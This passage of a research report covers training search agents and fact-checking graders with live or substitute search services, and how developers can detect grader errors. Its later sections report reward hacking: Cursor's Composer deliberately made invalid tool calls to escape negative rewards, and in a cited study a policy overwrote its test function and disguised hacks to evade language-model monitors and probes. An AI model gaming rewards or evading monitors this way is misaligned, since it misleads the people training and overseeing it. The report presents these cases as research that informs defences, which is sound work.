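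The paper also cites as evidence that the same queries led to more correct answers with Google than with the local collection. But Google searches far more pages, so even an agent that had adapted to the local retriever might do better with Google. In the service-swap test described earlier, the Google-trained agent's queries would also go through both engines.

The reward may partly explain why the transfer succeeded. A fifth of the reward depended on whether the agent searched only when it needed to, and the developers judged that need from eight earlier attempts at each question without tools. Search results don't affect that part of the reward, so the choice of search engine can't distort it.

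### Simulated services

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced Google with a language model. They recorded real searches and labelled each document as useful or noisy, depending on whether it contained enough information to answer the query. They then trained a model to write either kind on request. During the policy's training, this simulator answered each query with five documents of about 30 words. The share of noisy documents rose as training went on, and the grader compared the policy's final answer with a fixed answer key.

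The next table shows how a three-billion-parameter policy performed on seven sets of questions after training with different simulators. Every policy used live Google during the test. The costs are estimates for a run with about 64,000 searches.

| Search engine in training | Correct answers (%) | Cost of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with 3 billion parameters | 30.5 | $17.70 |
| Simulator with 7 billion parameters | 33.5 | $35.40 |
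| Simulator with 14 billion parameters | 34.5 | $70.80 |
| Google | 32.8 | $586.70 |

The Google figure uses SerpApi's prices. Qu and colleagues estimated Serper's rate at roughly $1 per thousand searches. At that rate, the same searches would cost about $64, slightly less than running the largest simulator. Whether simulation saves money therefore depends on the search provider, though simulation also avoids rate limits.

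The largest simulator may have beaten Google because it let Sun and colleagues control the difficulty. When they made half of the documents noisy throughout training, the score fell to 32.6%, about the same as with Google. The gradual schedule never made more than a quarter of the documents noisy, so it's unclear whether the gradual increase or the lower noise helped.

The simulator's instructions include the correct answer to the training question, so even a vague query can produce a document containing that answer. This could teach the policy to write careless queries. The scores with live Google suggest that this did little harm, but Sun and colleagues didn't compare the queries themselves.

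Simulated documents also contain invented facts, so they are a poor source of evidence about the world, though they can give a policy practice in searching. One "useful" document about the 2018 Tour de France correctly put Tom Dumoulin second but listed Geraint Thomas, who won the race, as third. In *ZeroSearch*, this error could mislead the policy but not change the mark for a given answer, because the answer key was fixed. If a grader like Meta's used the same document as evidence, it could reject a true claim that Thomas won.

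*SearchGym* avoids this problem by using a fictional world. Its developers generated a network of invented people, places and organisations, and had a language model write about 3,600 encyclopedia pages on them. They kept a link between two pages only if at least 5 of 15 test queries found the second page, and made about 41,000 questions from the links. The language model's work cost about $50 in total. A policy can't answer these questions from memory, and the answer key always agrees with the pages.

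The paper reports an average relative gain of 10.6% over a version of another search agent, ASearcher, that was trained on the live web. All the agents below started from the same seven-billion-parameter base model. On GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, two sets of research questions, they searched the live web and had four attempts at each question.

| Agent | Where it trained | GAIA (%) | xbench-DeepSearch (%) | Seven simpler sets, average (%) |
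|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | Local collection | 26.2 | 43.0 | 56.6 |
| ASearcher | Live web | 38.8 | 32.0 | 54.6 |
| *SearchGym* | Fictional world, then Wikipedia | 42.7 | 49.0 | 58.6 |

*SearchGym* compared its best checkpoint with ASearcher's published models, which were trained on different data. It trained its agent mainly on its own questions, with 200 extra steps on Wikipedia using questions from public datasets. On GAIA, *SearchGym*'s agent answered 44 of 103 questions correctly, and ASearcher's web-trained agent answered 40. The comparison shows that an inexpensive fictional world can produce a competitive agent, but not that it teaches more than the live web does. Comparing the two versions of ASearcher comes closer to testing that, but the results are mixed, with the web-trained version far ahead on GAIA and well behind on xbench-DeepSearch.

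### Learning the simulator's habits

A simulator replaces the live service's quirks with its own. In *VideoResearchAgent*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a local video search engine to train an agent that answers questions from online videos. They worried that if the right video usually came first, the agent could learn to trust the top result without watching it, and then do badly on the open web.

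Zhou and colleagues addressed this by varying the simulated results at random. For each search, the software could reorder the videos, add irrelevant ones, alter titles and descriptions, or leave out the right video. An agent trained this way improved more on the live web than one trained with fixed rankings. Its accuracy on the test questions rose from 36.7% before reinforcement learning to 40.5% after. They simulated only video search, which made it 34.5 to 64.6 times faster, and kept ordinary web search live during training.

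*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, provides the clearest sign that agents pick up different habits from simulated and live services. The team trained language models to imitate seven kinds of environment, including web search, and then used them to train agents. On WideSearch, a test of web research, an agent trained with simulated search scored 50.3%, against 45.6% for one trained with live search. Over training, the number of pages opened per task rose from about 2.5 to 4.0 with simulated search and fell from about 2.5 to 1.5 with live search.

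The simulator is less realistic than live search, but it can follow instructions such as hiding the answer from the search results, which forces the agent to open pages. That probably explains much of the difference. The agent trained on live search may have learned that snippets are usually enough, a habit that saves time but may have lowered its score on this test.

OpenAI simulated coding tools well enough that a discriminator could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones. To predict before release how a new coding model would behave, it replayed 120,000 recorded sessions from its own employees and had another language model imitate the tools. At first the simulated sessions passed as real only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of recorded tool calls and responses, and read-only connections to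 outside services. The rate rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the discriminator was guessing.

This simulation was used to evaluate the new model, not to train it. In training, a policy would have thousands of updates to find flaws that the discriminator had missed. It would also drift away from the behaviour in the recordings, leaving the simulator with fewer relevant examples to copy. The method also still depends partly on live services, through the read-only connections. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the full paper on this work, calls tool use the hardest case, because the simulator may have to reconstruct outside data that has since changed.

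### Rewards without searches

Some developers do all their fact-checking before training starts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward designed this way at the Chinese company Baidu, with four preparation steps.

1. The original model answers each prompt eight times.
2. A smaller model splits the answers into claims.
3. A verifier checks each claim against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025.
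4. The supported claims become a checklist for that prompt. The supported and refuted claims together train a truthfulness model, which learns to score a claim without looking anything up.

During training, half of the factual reward comes from the truthfulness model. The rest depends on how many checklist facts the answer includes and how many it gets wrong. Smaller reward terms cover length, format and general quality.

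Computing this reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward that searched for each claim. The preparation took 20 hours, so this approach saves time overall after about 78 steps, and the developer can reuse the prepared results in later runs.

With the Baidu reward, a 14-billion-parameter model's precision on biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, compared with 54.8% for the search-based reward. When training began from a version already trained on reasoning examples, the search-based reward gave higher precision, 57.6% to 55.7%, but the Baidu reward still gave better recall, mostly because of the checklist. With the truthfulness model as the only factual reward, precision on biographies reached 69.6%, but recall on LongWiki, another test, fell from 0.66 to 0.37.

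Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reinforce the original model's mistakes and that it can't teach new facts. A policy may also find false claims that the truthfulness model scores highly, which is the kind of problem that led DeepSeek to avoid learned reward models. The method suits models that answer from memory, but an agent that needs to learn to search has to practise on some kind of search engine.

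### Which errors remain?

All four substitutes keep the reward from changing over time and prevent most failed calls, although a developer's own servers can still break down. They do less to reduce the other two sources of error.

| Substitute | Planted or altered pages | Service habits |
|---|---|---|
| Pages saved for each prompt | Later changes have no effect, but anything planted earlier stays | Google's original choice of pages remains, and BM25 adds habits of its own |
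| Fixed collection | The same | The local retriever's habits replace Google's |
| Simulated service | Nobody can plant a page during training, but the simulator may have learned from planted text | The simulator's habits replace Google's |
| Reward without searches | Errors in the reference copy can enter the checklist and the truthfulness model | The truthfulness model's errors replace Google's |

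Saving pages can also make a temporary error permanent. Suppose a developer collects pages for 4,000 prompts in a week when Google sends false results to 10% of automated searches, a rate within the range Ahrefs reported. With one search per prompt, about 400 prompts would have bad evidence for the entire run. A live grader would also receive false results that week, but later searches might return the right pages. But the developer can inspect saved pages before training, remove the bad ones and keep the rest for an auditor. *SearchArt*'s cache offers less protection because it is filled during training.

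### The case for live training

Live search has the current facts and messy pages that attract developers to it. A policy trained on it also can't learn a simulator's quirks. If someone plants a false page, a moderator or the page's owner may remove it before the run ends, whereas a saved copy would affect every pass through the data.

The experimental support for live training is thin. Its best result from a matched comparison in 2026 is a 1.88-point lead in *ProMMSearchAgent*, based on one short run per condition. ASearcher's score on GAIA also favours the live web, but its other results don't. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the agent trained on simulated search did better. Live training probably has its largest advantage on questions about recent events, but none of these comparisons measured those questions separately.

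The comparisons between live and substitute search all concern agents that search before answering. None tests a grader that uses search results as evidence, as Meta's does. The agents seem to lose little accuracy with a fixed collection or a good simulator, and may even do better. A similar test for graders that check facts would be fairly simple. A developer could train two copies of a model with the same reward formula, with the grader using live Google results for one and saved pages for the other, and have people check the claims that both models make.

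## How can a developer detect and limit errors from a service that must stay live?

A model that answers questions about current events needs a grader that can find current pages, so stored copies won't work for long. The developer can still measure the live service's errors and limit the damage they do. The steps below are in the order a developer would apply them, and they use the example of a grader like Meta's, which searches the web for each claim in an answer.

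### Measure the grader before training

The developer collects answers from the untrained policy, has people check the claims against primary sources, and compares their verdicts with the grader's. Min and colleagues estimated that checking an answer costs $4, so checking 100 would cost $400.

A better measure of a grader than overall accuracy is J, the share of true claims it accepts minus the share of false claims it accepts. If 80% of the claims are true, a grader that accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but the policy learns nothing from it. *Rate or Fate* (2026) shows that, for a pass-or-fail reward with random errors, the advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the answers are good, and the grader passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Then J is 0.6, σ is 0.49 and the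 difference is 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect grader. If J is zero, the difference disappears, and if J is negative, training favours bad answers.

J also depends on which false claims the policy makes. In the earlier example of policies A and B, J was 0.90 for the careful policy and 0.05 for the one that repeated popular errors. Training can turn one kind of policy into the other, so a measurement made before training can go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors and recommends measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. It cites a grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but 17% from stronger ones.

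The developer should also separate the results by subject. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's grading with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its judgements on medical answers and 19.8% on science answers. A check like this can predict where training will go wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) sampled 16 solutions to each programming task before training and recorded which passed the original tests but failed a larger set. The tasks where this was most common were mostly the ones on which training later rewarded such solutions, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Checking by subject takes more labels, though, because with only 50 false claims on a subject, an acceptance rate of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

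### Decide what counts as evidence

A developer can restrict the grader to a list of approved sites (an allow-list). This keeps out most planted pages, including the forum posts that research agents often retrieve. It doesn't help when an approved site is wrong, and the grader will fail true claims that only unapproved sites confirm.

A developer can also accept a claim only if two search services both return support for it. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured that for search engines used as graders, but there are figures for language models used as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates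 Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between Google's own Gemini judges. The correlation was only 0.07 between the errors of leading judges and those of open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download. A weaker judge of a different kind may therefore add more information than another leading one.

The table uses invented acceptance rates to compare these rules. One row borrows a correlation of 0.4 from the research on judges.

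| Rule for accepting a claim | True claims accepted (%) | False claims accepted (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service supports it | 80 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Two services support it, with independent errors | 64 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Two services support it, with errors correlated at 0.4 | 70 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Two services with the same index support it | 80 | 20 | 0.60 |
| One service supports it, using an allow-list | 60 | 5 | 0.55 |

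None of the stricter rules raises J in this example. They accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones. They may still be worth using, because a policy can learn to make the kind of false claim that passes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors a policy can exploit may stall or ruin training, while random errors mostly slow it down. Under a stricter rule, though, the policy gets less reward for true but obscure facts.

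A second service adds expense but no protection if it uses the same index as the first. Serper and SerpApi, for example, both sell Google's results. Even independent search engines can return the same page, or several pages copied from one press release. A developer can merge passages with nearly identical wording before counting them, but this won't catch paraphrases.

### Keep service failures out of the update

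If a failed call results in a score of zero, the training update can discourage a correct answer. When the grader's search fails, the software still has the answer and can retry the search later, although training may have to wait. When one of the policy's searches fails mid-rollout, the software has to exclude or repair the rollout.

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes training software for programming agents that records why each rollout failed and excludes those that failed because the environment crashed. If more than half of the group is left, the software fills the gaps with copies of valid rollouts. Otherwise, it drops the group. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) removes only the training signal after a fatal tool error and protects the sound steps before it. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) excludes rollouts that ran out of space from the update but keeps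 their scores in the group average. Keeping the scores would be a mistake for service failures, because the false zero would still distort the other rollouts' advantages.

Excluding failures can also give the policy a way to avoid bad rewards. Cursor, which makes programming software, originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls when it trained its Composer model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

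A search agent could learn the same trick if, for instance, very long queries tend to time out. A developer can guard against this by resending failed queries later. If a query keeps failing, the query probably caused the error, and the rollout should stay in the update. A growing share of excluded rollouts is another warning sign. Neither check detects a false results page that looks like a successful response.

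### Give every rollout in a group the same evidence

The grader can gather its evidence once per prompt. It collects the claims from all the rollouts, merges those that state the same fact, searches for each one within a few minutes and checks every rollout against the pooled results. Two rollouts that give the same date in different words should then get the same verdict, and a change in Google's ranking can't affect only one of them. With four rollouts of 23 claims each, this takes at most 92 searches, the same number as searching separately for each rollout, though the judge has more text to read. The method works best for a policy that answers from memory. A policy that does its own searching must be able to send different queries, so its rollouts can share results only when their queries match.

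Shared evidence doesn't correct a false page, and it may make the page's influence more consistent. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) suggests that this consistency could matter. It trained models with deliberately faulty graders, including one that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's performance collapsed when this error occurred every time, but the model didn't exploit the error when it occurred half the time. Searching again whenever the prompt comes up at least makes it possible for a false page to disappear.

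The developer should also store every response. A developer who discovers an error later can then use the stored responses to find when it began, and restart training from a checkpoint saved before then.

### Send the same claims at intervals

To find out whether the service has changed, the developer needs to run a fixed list of claims with known answers, called a reference set, through the whole grader every day or week. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended a similar control set for benchmarks that used Perspective.

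Suppose the set has 400 claims, half of them false, and the grader gets 360 right at the start. That is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. If the grader later gets 86% right, the 4-point drop is about 2.7 standard errors, treating the original 90% as exact. If the two scores came from different sets of 400 claims, both would be uncertain, the standard error of the difference would be 2.3 points, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 12.

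Comparing the same claims one by one is much more sensitive, because it removes variation in how hard the claims are. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, a loss of 16 correct verdicts, because 18 verdicts went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,500 times. The comparison can also reveal changes that leave the average at 90%, such as 20 verdicts becoming wrong while 20 others become right. Judges can be inconsistent, so the developer should run the set twice on the first day to see how many verdicts change for that reason alone.

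When verdicts change, the developer can find the cause by giving today's judge the original search results, which were stored. If its verdicts on those results have changed, the judge caused the change, and otherwise the new search results did.

Search results may have changed because the facts have changed, so the reference set should include both settled claims, such as who ran a company on 1 March 2025, and current ones, such as who runs it now. If many settled claims start to fail, the service has probably changed. If only current claims fail, the developer should check a primary source, such as the company's own announcement, and update the known answer if it is out of date. If it is still right, the search engine may have started to favour older or less reliable pages.

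At about $1 per thousand searches, each round costs 40 cents plus the judge's fees. The queries should use the same provider and account as the training run but bypass the developer's cache, which would return old results. A set of 400 general claims will probably miss a planted page about one company, and it can't show what the policy has learned.

### Score the policy with a held-out grader

To test the policy itself, a developer should use a held-out grader with a different search engine and a different judge, and never train on its scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies checklist-based rewards, offers a schedule in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers every 20 steps. The developer tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of checklist items that only the training judge marks as met.

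If the reward rises while the held-out score stays flat or falls, the policy is probably reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and three stronger models as a held-out panel. The reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the checklist items that the grader newly credited early in training and 65% at the end. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

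A few early checks aren't enough, because reward hacking can start hundreds of steps into training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge so that they could tell when hacking began. It began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight set-ups and never began in the other two. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and suggests examining each component of the reward first when this happens.

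A held-out grader misses any error it shares with the training grader, so people still need to check a sample of answers during training.

### Evidence from training runs

Most of this procedure has no published test. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared training runs on a live service with and without an allow-list, shared evidence, a reference set or agreement between search engines. Gupta and Joshi also found no test of combined judges in reinforcement learning. There is better evidence on held-out graders and on monitors, which check for reward hacking during training so that the software can penalise or remove suspicious rollouts.

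In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda tested monitors on three tasks with known loopholes. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ten times in each condition. In the programming task, the model could earn full reward by replacing the function that tested its code. One monitor was a language model that judged each answer. The other was a probe, a small classifier that read Qwen3-4B's internal activations.

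When the software subtracted a penalty for each flagged answer, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors gave the policy no pattern to learn. With the real judge, the policy learned to make its hacks look innocent, and the share of hacks followed by an explanation rose from 5% to 29%.

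These results show weaknesses in two of the steps above. Four judges had performed similarly before training, but the policy solved 19.4% of problems after training with the best of them and 12.7% after training with another. A developer can therefore learn little about how well a grader will withstand training by measuring it beforehand. Held-out judges were also not fully independent of the judge used in training. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

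Removing flagged rollouts instead of penalising them stopped the policy from altering its internal activations to evade the probe. The policy still found hacks that the probe missed, and removal did not help when the language-model judge did the flagging.

The biography task is most similar to the rewards discussed here. Its reward combined correctness, detail and quality, with a loophole that gave detail double weight. The table shows average scores on test prompts, from 0 to 1.

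| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights, no monitor | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight on detail, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Double weight, simple judge penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Double weight, improved judge penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Double weight, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge penalty used a more capable judge and flagged answers more readily, and the model trained on easier prompts. These changes eliminated the hacking, but correctness was still well below the 0.49 reached with equal weights and no monitor. A developer who can find the fault in a reward formula should correct it before adding a monitor.

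The improved judge's success may not carry over to live services. The biography grader checked claims against a stored extract of about 2,000 tokens from each person's Wikipedia page, and people agreed with 88.5% of a sample of its verdicts. Outside companies ran the checking models, but the evidence never changed, and Wong and colleagues did not test what happens when a service changes. They also knew each loophole and could label every hack, which a developer who uses live search usually can't do. Their language-model monitor read only the prompt and the answer, which is enough to detect padding but not to distinguish a false claim that passes because of a planted page from any other claim.

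The warnings about evasion are more likely to carry over, although they come from one small model trained without written reasoning. The policy evaded the real monitors because their errors followed patterns it could learn, and a search engine's behavior also follows such patterns.
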